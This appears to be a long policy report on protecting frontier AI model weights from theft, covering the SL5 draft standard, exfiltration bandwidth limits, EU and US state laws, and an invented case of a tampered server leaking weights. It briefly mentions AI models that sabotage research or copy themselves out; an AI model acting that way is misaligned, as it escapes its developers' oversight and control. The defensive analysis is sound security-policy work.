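The draft leaves each company to set its own limit, based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects, so that theft would take too long to be practical. A thief would need about 93 days to copy one terabyte (8 trillion bits) at 1 megabit per second. The table gives the times for other limits, and for a compressed or partial copy a tenth of the size. RAND advised companies to assume that such a copy would be good enough. The last column shows how much text could leave legitimately, at about four bytes per token.

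| Outbound limit | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time to copy 100 gigabytes | Text that could leave (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 22 hours | 312,500 |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days | 31,250 |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 93 days | 3,125 |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years | 2.5 years | 313 |

At 1 megabit per second, a thief could take a useful copy of a one-terabyte model in nine days, so that limit would be too loose unless the company was confident of noticing the theft within a week. For SL3, RAND suggests keeping yearly output below 1% of the weights' size, or about 2.5 kilobits per second for a model this large. That limit is roughly 400 times stricter, but it would allow the whole company only about 80 tokens a second.

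Automated research would need much more bandwidth. If 1,000 AI agents run in the enclave and each writes 50 tokens a second, sending out everything they write would take 1.6 megabits per second. Most of that text may be the models' reasoning, which the draft suggests removing before the answers leave. If reasoning makes up nine tenths of the text, the company needs only 160 kilobits per second. A thief who took over a whole link of that size could steal the smaller copy in about 58 days.

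A thief probably could not use the whole link undetected, because the researchers would notice that they had stopped getting answers. If the company's monitoring would catch anyone using more than 5% of the link, a thief who stayed under that limit would need over three years to copy the data. The copy would still be inside the wider SL5 network, and someone would have to carry it out of a guarded building.

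If a company has four enclaves, each with its own limit of 1 megabit per second, a thief with access to all of them could take a quarter of the weights from each and have a full copy in 23 days instead of 93. As with RAND's monthly allowances for researchers, a company with several enclaves also needs a limit on their combined output.

### Training in more than one place

Some developers may want to train a model across several data centres because one site cannot supply enough electricity. The sites have to keep exchanging updates to the weights, and the full set of updates can be about as large as the model. In ordinary training, the chips exchange these updates after every step, often within seconds.

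The draft would make this impossible because it requires each enclave to be in a single building and prohibits direct network connections between enclaves. At the limit of 1 megabit per second, a single exchange of one terabyte would take three months. Anything over the limit would have to travel on encrypted drives.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that sites could exchange updates by courier once a day during reinforcement learning. A one-terabyte drive delivered daily carries as much data as a connection of about 93 megabits per second, so the amount of data is manageable, but the delay is a problem. A 90-day training run would have only 90 exchanges, and the copies of the model at different sites would diverge between exchanges. Researchers would have to find out whether this made the final model worse.

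The ban would be unnecessary if companies could secure long-distance links against the most capable states. The draft already allows encrypted links between other parts of the SL5 network, using two encryption devices from different makers in a row so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether this would be enough for the weights, and they invite evidence that might change the rule. The answer could determine whether a developer needs one enormous site or can use several smaller ones, which matters a great deal to its costs.

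### What the draft leaves open

Private companies may be unable to vet their staff well enough to stop foreign intelligence services, because they lack the government's investigative powers and access to its secret records. California and Illinois privacy laws may also limit how closely a company can monitor its employees. It is unclear how to screen foreign citizens as thoroughly as US citizens, and Thiergart has said that foreign citizens make up an extremely high proportion of developers' technical staff.

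The draft leaves some expensive details unsettled, including whether an enclave needs its own building, its own room or only its own cabinet, and how much shielding the cabinets need. It also has no measures specifically against an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out, though Thiergart and colleagues expect to cover the subject in a later version.

They are also unsure whether the inspection process would be meaningful. Under the draft, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager approves its buildings, whereas a government inspector approves intelligence agencies' secure rooms. A manager under pressure to open a data centre on time has a reason to approve it.

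The task force aims to have all this ready by 2028 or 2029. Chips are likely to be the main obstacle. If a company agreed a design with a manufacturer in late 2026 and the chip took three years, it would arrive in late 2029, at the end of that period. RAND thought in 2024 that the engineering for SL5 might take five years, which would also mean finishing in about 2029.

In *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), RAND is more optimistic about a narrower task, arguing that companies can already use proven technology to build SL5 facilities for running finished models. The design includes data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. These facilities would have fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would not suit the kind of laboratory the SL5 draft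 has to protect, which changes its code every day.

### Work since March 2026

Thiergart now runs Security Level 5, the organisation named in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 recommendations. In a call for research fellows on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, her team says it will build a prototype SL5 data centre with frontier AI companies and is already working on mock-ups. Fellows might test components at the site, measure how much the isolated network slows researchers down, or help write the next version of the standard.

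The measurements of researchers' productivity could be the most useful result. A company deciding whether to switch to SL5 will want to know whether its staff would lose 5% of their output or half of it, and nobody knows yet. A prototype would also give attackers hired by the team a real system to try to break into.

There is no public sign that any developer has adopted the draft, though one that had might keep quiet for security reasons.

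### Other private standards

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) is an overlay-style standard for a lower security level. It adapts 262 controls from the same NIST catalogue to protect weights against crime syndicates and insiders, and covers 31 of the more feasible attack methods. RAND paid for the work from its own income and philanthropic gifts.

RAND's SL3 standard has six times as many controls as the task force's SL5 draft because it is a complete standard, while the draft covers only the parts that cannot wait. RAND thinks a company could put the SL3 controls in place within six to twelve months. A developer could use both documents, spending the next year reaching SL3 while negotiating with chip makers and looking for a site suitable for SL5.

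The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body funded by its member companies, which would be expected to follow any security practices it recommends. Its advice is therefore likely to be feasible for them, but they have little reason to approve advice that would cost them hundreds of millions of dollars. A foundation, by contrast, can pay for a standard that no company would have commissioned.

This guidance is of little use to customers or governments unless someone can check whether companies follow it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* give auditors specific steps, such as confirming that a company has policies for model assurance and tracks their versions. Two auditors could do this quickly and would probably agree on the answer, but they would be checking documents rather than how well the company protects its weights.

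The same is true of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Committees of experts, most of them paid by their employers, write such standards, and the International Organization for Standardization covers its own costs with members' fees and sales. Accredited outside auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, but no one offers certification for SL5. The certificate shows that the company has a sound process for managing its AI systems, but it doesn't measure how long a foreign intelligence service would need to steal the weights.

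The SL5 draft has the opposite weakness, because no outside body certifies that a company meets its demands. The demands are concrete enough for a skilled inspector to test, for example by trying to make a chip run unsigned code. But the draft lets each company set the outbound limit and the frequency of leak tests, so two inspectors might disagree about whether a company had passed. A funder could pay an independent group to propose figures for models of different sizes and write a test for each control.

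### How a private draft reaches an official body

A private group can publish a standard, but it can't require anyone to follow it. NIST's documents are also voluntary for private companies, but contracts often require them. According to a law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, procurement rules already require federal contractors to follow SP 800-53, and some purchases require NIST's supply-chain guide as well. If NIST adopted part of the SL5 draft, a developer that wanted to sell to the US government might eventually have to comply with it.

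Anyone can try to influence NIST's standards, because NIST publishes a concept or draft, collects comments and holds workshops before it settles on a final text. It also runs a Slack group where outsiders can discuss proposals for its AI security overlays with its staff. IST has already drawn on the task force's research in a formal response to NIST, and Thiergart's team wants to work with NIST and AI companies on voluntary standards. Since the SL5 draft uses NIST's control numbers and format, NIST could copy a paragraph into an overlay with little rewriting.

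NIST has been slow to produce those overlays, however. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and planned to issue the first public draft early in the government's 2026 financial year, which began that October. In January 2026 it released only an outline, *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), for discussion at a workshop on its Cyber AI Profile, a guide to applying its general cybersecurity framework to AI. The outline covers predictive AI, such as a system that estimates whether a borrower will repay a loan, and has little to do with frontier models.

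In late October 2026, that outline was still the newest document on NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. The name had changed because a presidential order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST lists security controls for AI developers as one of five proposed subjects. Rules on model weights would naturally belong in that overlay, but NIST has not yet published an outline of it.

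A second NIST project is closer to the task force's subject. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft published in July 2026, covers threats to the computers, storage and networks in AI data centres. Guo works at NIST's computer security division and Tomlinson at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The draft compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has a security overlay. NIST took comments until 25 September and intends the analysis as groundwork for later guidelines.

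The two drafts fit together fairly well. Guo and Tomlinson leave buildings, staff and supply chains to another initiative, and the SL5 draft covers all three among its five areas. But Guo and Tomlinson describe data centres that exchange data with outside systems, while an SL5 network has no outside connections. NIST is therefore more likely to borrow particular controls, such as those for chips or staff vetting, than to adopt the whole SL5 design.

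Europe has moved faster on standards for computing platforms. In June 2026 the European standards body ETSI published TS 104 033, a technical specification for platforms that run AI (Help Net Security, *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, 2026). The specification bans remote access to the most powerful administrator accounts. It also calls for AI chips to keep different customers' work apart, for decryption tied to particular hardware, and for a verifiable record of how developers built and trained each model.

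Some of these ideas are also in the SL5 draft, but ETSI wrote its specification for ordinary data centres, including ones that many customers share, and built it on an earlier ETSI framework. ETSI's members, which include companies, public bodies and research institutes, write its specifications in committee. A small privately funded group would therefore usually have to join ETSI or persuade a member to propose its text. An ETSI committee can approve a technical specification itself. A full European Standard also needs a vote by national standards bodies, which takes longer but gives the text more weight.

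### Should developers' own staff help set the bar?

The SL5 draft thanks 19 people by name. Four of them worked for Anthropic, including its deputy head of information security, and one was OpenAI's head of information security. Another three had held senior security posts at Google or Google DeepMind. Several others, including two from Irregular, run or work for companies that might profit from stricter security. The list was unfinished when the task force published it, and being listed does not mean that a person endorses the whole draft.

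One objection is that people will not write rules that make their employers' lives difficult, and parts of the draft are consistent with this. The draft lets the company set its own outbound limit and approve its own buildings, and it allows longer gaps between staff screenings than RAND wanted at SL3. The task force also says it tries to take account of competitive pressure and the need for fast innovation.

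But to meet the rest of the draft standard, companies would have to cut their main research network off from the internet, buy chips that don't exist yet and perhaps give up training across several sites. A committee that simply wanted to protect its employers would be unlikely to propose this. According to IST, one AI company's head of security encouraged the task force to keep pushing for stricter requirements. Security staff may want a strict standard because it strengthens their case for a bigger budget. Large developers could also gain from expensive rules if governments made them compulsory, since smaller rivals might be unable to afford them.

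The reply to the objection is that outsiders don't know how the systems work. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart argued that the usual government methods would fail at AI companies because clearances take too long, strict separation between teams would slow research too much, and engineers would refuse to move to a data centre in the desert. She advised people outside the companies to work on what the companies' security leads said they needed. The draft follows this advice by using private vetting and allowing connected offices in cities.

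Her reply is persuasive on factual questions, since only a developer's staff can say how much data researchers need to take out of an enclave, or which jobs need direct access to the weights. It is less persuasive on how much inconvenience a company should accept. Engineers may well refuse to move to the desert, but a city office gives a foreign intelligence service another building to attack, and the people who would have to move are not the best judges of whether that risk is worth taking.

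The task force could separate these two kinds of question. For the outbound limit, developers' staff would estimate how much output their research needs, and former intelligence officers would estimate how small a useful copy of the weights could be. The task force has members with the right experience, including a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency. Someone with no stake in an AI company would then set the limit and publish the reasons. If researchers needed more output than was safe, the company could not solve this by raising the limit, because the draft requires other controls when a model is not much larger than the data that has to leave.

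## How responsibility for protecting model weights is divided

No developer could meet a standard like the SL5 draft alone. A developer can decide who may read its weights, but it often rents the building from a data-centre operator, buys its chips from another company, and depends on a government to warn it that a foreign intelligence service is targeting it. The AI laws passed so far put nearly all the duties on the developer.

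### Who can do each task, who must, and who pays

The third column counts duties under AI laws and voluntary codes. General cybersecurity, employment and contract law may add others.

| Task | Who has the means | Who has a duty | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff vetting | Developers, for interviews and references; governments, for criminal and intelligence records | Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice | Developers; governments, for security clearances |
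| Access to weights | Developers, and cloud operators whose machines hold copies | Developers, under EU law and the security plans that US states make them publish | Developers; foundations fund some research on tools |
| Building security | Data-centre operators | Developers, under EU law; operators, by contract | Operators, who recover the cost through rent |
| Chip security | Chip makers | Nobody directly, though signatories of the EU code agree to use protected chips "as appropriate" | Chip makers and their customers; foundations fund some prototypes |
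| Supply chain | Server makers, shippers and operators; governments, for tracing foreign interference | Mostly whoever the contract names | Buyers, through the price |
| Threat intelligence | Intelligence agencies; large cloud companies, for attacks on their own networks | Nobody has to warn a developer | Taxpayers; companies, for their own monitoring |
| Incident response | Developers, operators and hired specialists | Developers must report some incidents | Developers and operators, as their contract provides |
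| Prosecution | Governments | Public prosecutors, who choose their cases | Taxpayers |

Developers responsible for protecting model weights often can't secure the chips and buildings they rely on. A developer can't redesign a chip it has already bought, and it may not have access to the room where its servers are kept. This is less of a problem for Google, which develops models, designs chips and runs its own data centres, than for a company that rents its chips and data centres.

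Private funders have no duty to protect model weights and can stop funding the work at any time. They can support better tools for the first five tasks, but they cannot read intercepted messages or arrest spies.

### What European law requires

*Article 55* of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly the most capable ones) to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article does not mention weights, but the European Commission's *Recital 115*, an explanatory passage in the same law, suggests securing them along with algorithms, servers and data sets, and lists theft and accidental leaks among the dangers.

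"Adequate" is vague, so the EU also has a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) asks each developer to set a "Security Goal" naming the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects given what its models can do. RAND's SL3 covers criminals and insiders, so a serious goal should reach at least that level. A developer needs to plan for foreign states only if it expects them to attack, but a frontier developer would struggle to argue that it expects no such attacks.

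The code then lists measures for protecting weights that the developer has not published:

- an internal register of every device and place that holds a copy;
- alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage;
- strong encryption, with the keys in a dedicated security chip;
- checks at least every six months on which people and programs have access;
- limits on output from any interface to the weights;
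- background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change them;
- regular inspections of data centres for unauthorised people and devices.

It also covers sabotage, which RAND's 2024 study left out. Developers agree to check training data for signs of tampering and to isolate models so that they can't copy themselves out. They periodically test their staff's integrity, which might mean offering a researcher a fake bribe.

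A developer may replace a listed measure if the substitute achieves the same purpose. Before putting a model on the market, the developer must explain to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, how its defences meet its goal and how far they follow relevant guidance. The code cites RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* as an example of such guidance, so a donor-funded study has become a reference point for a regulator.

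The security commitment exempts any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of a model anyone can download. Open-weight models are about three months behind by Raschka's figures, so a developer might be free of the commitment soon after releasing a model. The exemption makes sense for theft, but not for sabotage, because customers may go on using the older model for years. The code also has no rule for comparing two models when the open one is better at mathematics but worse at hacking. Article 55 has no such exemption, so a developer that stopped protecting the older model might still be breaking the law.

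These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can now demand information, ask for access to a model or order a recall, which could cost a developer far more than any fine under the American state laws.

### California, New York and Illinois

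Three US states have passed comprehensive laws on frontier models, and all three mention model weights. Their main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

*California SB 53* (2025) requires such a developer to publish and follow a framework that sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the developer's practices for securing "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. SB 53 does not define "unreleased", but the sensible reading is that the term covers any weights the developer has not published, including those of a closed model that customers already use.

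The law sets no minimum level of protection. A developer that accurately described its weak security would seem to comply. If a developer breaks its own framework or misleads the public about following it, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The developer in the earlier example spent $216 million on security. If it could save $50 million by quietly dropping one promised measure, the threat of a single penalty would not deter it, though the publicity might.

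The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same clause on weights as California's law. It requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles weight protection, while California requires a description only of how the developer "approaches" it. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and large developers will share the office's costs. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

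An earlier version of RAISE contained a stricter rule that never took effect. It would have required "reasonable" technical and physical cybersecurity protections, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A court could then have asked whether a developer's security was good enough, not just whether it matched the description. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* recounts that Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026.

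New York could still set a minimum standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's financial regulator has broad power to make rules under the amended act and almost a decade of experience in policing cybersecurity. A bill before the New York State Senate would require the regulator to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that federal agencies should likewise be able to turn the industry's best practices into standards and hold companies to them.

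#### A theft that nobody has to report

All three states require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but the theft of weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copies a frontier model and keeps it for its own use, the developer may not have to report the theft. If the theft later caused death or injury, the developer would have to report it, but by then the thief would have had the weights for months or years.

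This is the worst gap in the state laws, because a government can't investigate a theft it hasn't heard of. An earlier New York State Senate text would have closed much of it by covering theft of the weights, or unauthorised access to them, whenever the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm. It didn't require anyone to be hurt first, though a company might have argued that a theft alone didn't show such a risk.

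Europe is stricter here. The EU code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The theft of a frontier model would surely count as one.

| Rule | What it says about weights | Who sets the level of protection | Deadline for reporting a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Requires "adequate" protection for the model; a recital names weights | The developer at first, and the Commission if it disagrees | "Without undue delay", if it is a serious incident |
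| EU Code of Practice | Lists measures for unpublished weights | The developer, through its Security Goal | Five days |
| California's SB 53 | The framework must describe how the developer secures them | The developer | 15 days, if someone dies or is injured |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same, "in detail" | The developer, unless the regulator makes rules | 72 hours, on the same condition |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same as California | The developer, with a yearly audit from 2028 | 72 hours, on the same condition |

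### What the Illinois audits will check

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. The audits begin in January 2028 under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an engrossed text that predates the signing.

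The bill requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor each year that has employed or contracted experts in frontier model safety. The developer pays, but it cannot make the fee depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The bill doesn't define a financial interest. Shares would plainly count, but a sales partnership like the one between Anthropic and Accenture might not.

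The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Because those documents may describe how to reach the weights, the developer can insist that the auditor read them on site and take no notes away. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

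The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following the developer's own framework. If the framework allows no more than 50 people to read the weights directly and the access records list 80, the auditor could report a deviation. Whether 50 was already too many is harder to judge, and the bill doesn't clearly require the auditor to do so. However, the auditor must give a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, and a bold auditor might use it to say the limit was too loose.

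These audits should therefore be better at detecting when a developer breaks its commitments than when those commitments are too weak. They are still an improvement, since outsiders now mostly have to guess whether a developer meets SL2.

### What developers have promised

Because the state laws enforce each company's own framework, the wording of the frameworks matters more than when they were voluntary. In 2025 Google DeepMind promised SL2, which is a low standard, but an auditor could compare the promise with RAND's list. An auditor would have little to check in OpenAI's 2025 framework, in which Nevo found no specific security measures.

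Developers have an incentive to keep their security promises vague. A developer that promises SL3 and misses one requirement has broken its framework, but one that promises "appropriate security" and has the same shortfall probably has not. A legal minimum would remove much of this incentive, because developers with vague promises would have to meet it too.

Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but under the new version it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Security is one of the safeguards the policy covers, so the change removed a penalty Anthropic had set for itself if its security fell short. Anthropic reasonably argues that pausing alone would let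 a less careful rival take the lead, but this also shows that a voluntary promise offers little assurance when keeping it would put the company at a competitive disadvantage.

The three state laws allow such changes. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the justification.

In September 2026, six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also signed an accord with the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these is specific to weights, and no court can enforce the accord. The auditor could still review weight security if the company asked.

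### What only a government can do

A developer with unlimited money would still depend on the state for four things.

**Clearances and background data** are needed first, because they affect whom a company hires. A developer can call a candidate's referees, but it can't find out that the candidate met a known intelligence officer. A government agency may have a record of the meeting. The agency could check names for the company and answer yes or no, or it could grant full clearances after months of investigation. Nevo suggests a new screening process for AI staff that balances security against speed. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber defence agency, would run it with the agency that handles clearances. He cites the rules for nuclear power as a precedent. American nuclear plants send workers' fingerprints to the FBI through their regulator,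 then decide themselves whom to admit.

Classified warnings are useful only if someone at the company is cleared to receive them. If an agency learns from an informant that a recruit starting next month works for a foreign intelligence service, telling the personnel department could expose the informant. A cleared security chief could hear the details in a secure room and keep the recruit away from the weights. A company with no cleared staff might get only a general warning to be careful about hiring.

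**Counter-intelligence** means working against the spies themselves, for example by following them, tapping their phones with a warrant or feeding them false information. A developer that tried this would be committing crimes. Agencies may prefer to watch a spy for a year to find his colleagues rather than arrest him at once, while the developer would want him removed immediately. The AI laws don't settle which of them decides.

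Prosecution probably deters employees more than foreign states. A researcher in San Francisco who sells weights knows to expect prison if caught. A foreign intelligence officer who stays abroad will not stand trial in California, though an indictment may stop him travelling. A trial may also force the developer to discuss its security in public, giving the developer another reason to keep quiet about a theft.

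A government can use these powers only if it knows where to apply them, and developers have most of the relevant evidence. The narrow reporting rules therefore weaken the government's role in protecting model weights as well as the developers' role.

### A tampered server in a rented data centre

An invented case shows how a task can end up being no party's responsibility. In 2028 a large American developer, which has signed the EU code, rents space in an Irish data centre. The data centre's operator buys 10,000 new servers for the developer. While the servers are in transit, agents of a foreign state open one and replace the software on its management controller, a small computer that lets technicians restart and repair the server remotely. They then reseal the box, and it arrives on time.

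The operator's staff check the serial number and the seal and install the server, which is all their contract requires. The server's maker tested it at the factory, before the tampering, and the shipping company promised only to deliver it undamaged, so all three have done their jobs.

Under the EU code, the developer has promised regular inspections of the site for unauthorised devices. But an inspector walking through the hall wouldn't notice if the software on a server's controller had been altered, because the hardware would look normal. To find the change, someone would have to read the controller's software and compare it with the maker's original. The developer can't do this because the operator owns the machine and the contract doesn't let the developer open it.

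The developer now loads a copy of its weights, which pass through the server's main memory on their way to the AI chips. This controller can read that memory. The SL5 draft calls for chips that receive the weights in encrypted form, so the controller would be able to read nothing useful. The operator bought ordinary chips because they were cheaper and the developer hadn't insisted on the other kind.

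The controller then sends the weights out in small pieces over the management network, the separate connection that technicians use for repairs. The developer strictly limits outbound data, but only on its own connection. The operator runs the management network and monitors it for faults but not for theft.

#### Who should have paid to look?

Suppose that reading and comparing the controller software costs $300 per server, or $3 million for all 10,000. Inspection would cut the chance that a tampered server leads to a theft from 1% to 0.5%. The developer would lose $5 billion from a theft, as in the earlier example, so inspection is worth $25 million to it. The contract limits the operator's liability to $20 million, so inspection is worth only $100,000 to the operator.

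It makes sense for the operator, given its own interests, not to pay for inspections, but the developer would gladly pay for them. They need only a contract that gives the developer the right to inspect and specifies who covers the cost of the delay. Checking a sample of servers would save money but do little to detect tampering. If the agents tampered with one of 10,000 servers, a random check of 500 would have a 5% chance of including it.

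#### After the theft

An intelligence agency might learn that agents are intercepting servers at a certain port, but have a cleared contact only at the developer and none at the operator. The developer might not know which port the operator's suppliers use. Nevo wants the US Commerce Department to map AI supply chains down to shipping routes and handling procedures, which could show whether the operator's servers pass through that port.

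Three months later, a technician notices odd traffic at night, assumes the controller is faulty and replaces it. He sends the old one, which is the best evidence of the crime, back to the manufacturer under warranty. None of the AI laws described here requires the operator to tell the developer, although a good contract would.

If the developer does find out, it has five days to tell the EU's AI Office. California, New York and Illinois require no report unless someone is hurt. If someone is hurt later, the RAISE Act expressly leaves the developer free to argue that somebody else was responsible, such as the operator, the shipper or the foreign state. The next Illinois audit might find full compliance, because the framework never mentioned the management network.

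Irish police might investigate, but the agents opened the box in another country and have gone home. At that point, a government could help most by warning every other developer whose servers were shipped through the same port.

The developer could have prevented most of this by going through the table with the operator before signing the lease and writing one name beside each task. That costs little compared with the inspections. Assigning the tasks would not have stopped a state that corrupted the server at the factory, since the inspector's "original" software would have contained the same change.

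### Nevo's national sprint

Nevo's proposal would give the US government a role in nearly every row of the table. The White House's National Security Council and its science office would lead a two-to-three-year programme to make SL5 possible before anyone needs it.

| Area | Main tasks | Who would lead |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Audit the code that AI companies depend on; rewrite weak parts; prove mathematically that critical programs do what they should | The National Security Agency (NSA), with CISA; DARPA, the defence research agency |
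| Hardware | Release government anti-tamper technology; fund secure chips; map supply chains and approve trusted suppliers | DARPA and the National Science Foundation; the Commerce Department |
| Staff | Screen people with sensitive access; advise on access controls; protect people who receive threats | CISA, with the clearance agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Buildings | Study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible; build small pilots; then build full-scale sites | The defence or energy department |
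| Operations | Attack important AI systems every quarter as a test; collect and share intelligence on threats | The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA |

Some of the tasks extend existing work. DARPA has a programme for translating software from C, a programming language in which certain memory errors are easy to make, into Rust, which prevents many of them. Nevo wants to build on that programme for AI systems, whose developers may have billions of lines of code to protect. For new hardware, he asks for at least "Technology Readiness Level 5", meaning that a component has worked under realistic conditions, not only in a laboratory.

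The anti-tamper proposal might be the best value. The government already has ways to protect equipment from physical attack but keeps some of them secret, so chip makers and start-ups may be spending money to reinvent them. Releasing a design costs little, but it also lets foreign engineers look for ways around it, and the same technology may be protecting American weapons.

The quarterly attacks would test defences far harder than a private firm could. The agencies would use software flaws that nobody else knows about, physical break-ins, deception and employees' credentials, and the developer would have to fix serious weaknesses quickly. But once a developer has seen one of these unknown flaws and reported it to the software's maker, the NSA can no longer use it to spy on other countries. An agency might therefore hold back its best methods, which would leave the developer too confident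 in its defences.

The pilot data centres would run finished models but not train new ones. They would let the government test individual parts of an SL5 site and handle sensitive work for government customers. In an emergency, they could also house a model that proved after training to be more dangerous than expected. RAND's later work on secure data centres for running models suggests that this part is feasible with existing technology.

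The government would own the full-scale sites, and companies would help run them, much as contractors run the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Nevo estimates that these sites would cost tens of billions of dollars but gives no figure for any other part of the sprint. That makes the parts hard to compare, but he says each would be worth doing alone, so Congress could pay for the software and screening work without committing to the sites.

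Nevo says the government could later require companies to use the results, reward those that do, or let them choose. If they could choose, they would still have their current reasons for spending too little.

### The case against bringing the state in

Secrecy would make the system harder to check. If the government classifies a security standard, independent researchers can't criticise it and companies can deflect awkward questions by saying the details are secret, so errors last longer. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because nobody should publish a detailed description of the defences. But agencies could still publish the number of tests, the share that succeeded and the time companies took to fix what went wrong.

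Governments also lose secrets. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. A new database of everyone with access to frontier weights, listing their debts and foreign relatives, would help anyone planning to bribe one of them.

A government that guards the weights could end up controlling them. If it owns the building, screens the staff and knows from its own test attacks how to get in, it would be well placed to copy a model or decide who may use it. A future administration might want the model for surveillance at home. Companies and governments in other countries might also have some reason to stop trusting American models, and might do so. Confidential computing could help by letting the company keep the encryption keys to weights stored in a government building, but it would have to withstand attacks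 by the NSA, and nobody has shown that it could.

Requiring clearances would probably slow research. Suppose a developer hires 500 researchers a year and each waits six months for a clearance. It would lose 250 years of work annually. At $1 million per researcher per year, the delay would cost $250 million, more than the developer in the earlier example spent on security. Many of the best candidates are foreign citizens, who might never get a clearance. If only 50 of the 500 needed one, the delay would cost $25 million. RAND's SL3 allows no more than 20 people to copy the weights, so a small number seems realistic, provided that officials don't extend the requirement to everyone.

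Large companies can afford compliance departments and lobbyists that a small rival may not have. An approved list of chip suppliers would favour those already on it. A secure national data centre would have room for only a few developers, and the government would have to choose which. The state laws avoid part of this problem by exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue from their heaviest duties, but that leaves a dangerous model at a small developer less well guarded.

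These objections apply most strongly to government-owned data centres and compulsory clearances. They apply much less to warnings, yes-or-no name checks and prosecutions of thieves, because none of these gives an agency custody of the weights or a say over research. A company would have to share more with the government to get better warnings, but it could limit the extra information to the names of its suppliers, the ports they use and any attempt to steal its weights.

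## How private funding and public programmes fit together

Governments also fund research on AI risks, and private donors often fund the same or similar research. Donors' money can add to a public programme, start work that a government later takes over, support work that governments don't fund, or replace money a government would otherwise have spent.

### Telling the four relations apart

| What the private money does | Evidence that would show it |
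|---|---|
| Adds to a public programme | The government still spends what it had planned before the gift, and more work gets done |
| Starts work that government takes over | Public money later pays for the same team, tool or service |
| Fills a gap | Officials had declined the work, or stopped it, before the donor stepped in |
| Replaces public spending | The government spends less than it had planned, and nothing else explains the cut |

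All of these tests depend on what the government would have done without the donor, which outsiders seldom know. Suppose a ministry plans to spend £15 million on research and a donor offers another £12 million. If the ministry keeps to its plan, researchers get £27 million. If it cuts its own share to £8 million, they get £20 million, so the donor has added only £5 million of research and saved the ministry £7 million. This is crowding out again, except that the ministry, rather than the AI developer, cuts its spending. The ministry could announce a large joint fund in either case, so the announcement would not show which had happened.

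Economists have looked for this effect in health aid, which offers far more data. In 2010 Chunling Lu and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* that each dollar of health aid to a developing country's government led it to cut its own health spending by between $0.43 and $1.14. Two years later Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid re-examined the data and found that the result depended heavily on a few unusual observations. AI security has only a handful of public programmes, most of them a few years old, so nobody could yet measure the effect there with any confidence.

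The classic example of a government taking over privately started work is Andrew Carnegie's public libraries. Carnegie paid for the buildings, but a town normally had to promise a yearly budget worth a tenth of his gift before it received the money. AI security has no equally clear example. The EU's Code of Practice cites RAND's donor-funded study of model weights, but this does not commit the European Commission to any spending. NIST has not yet adopted the SL5 draft. A foundation that wants a government to eventually run a prototype secure data centre could, like Carnegie, ask for a written commitment before funding it.

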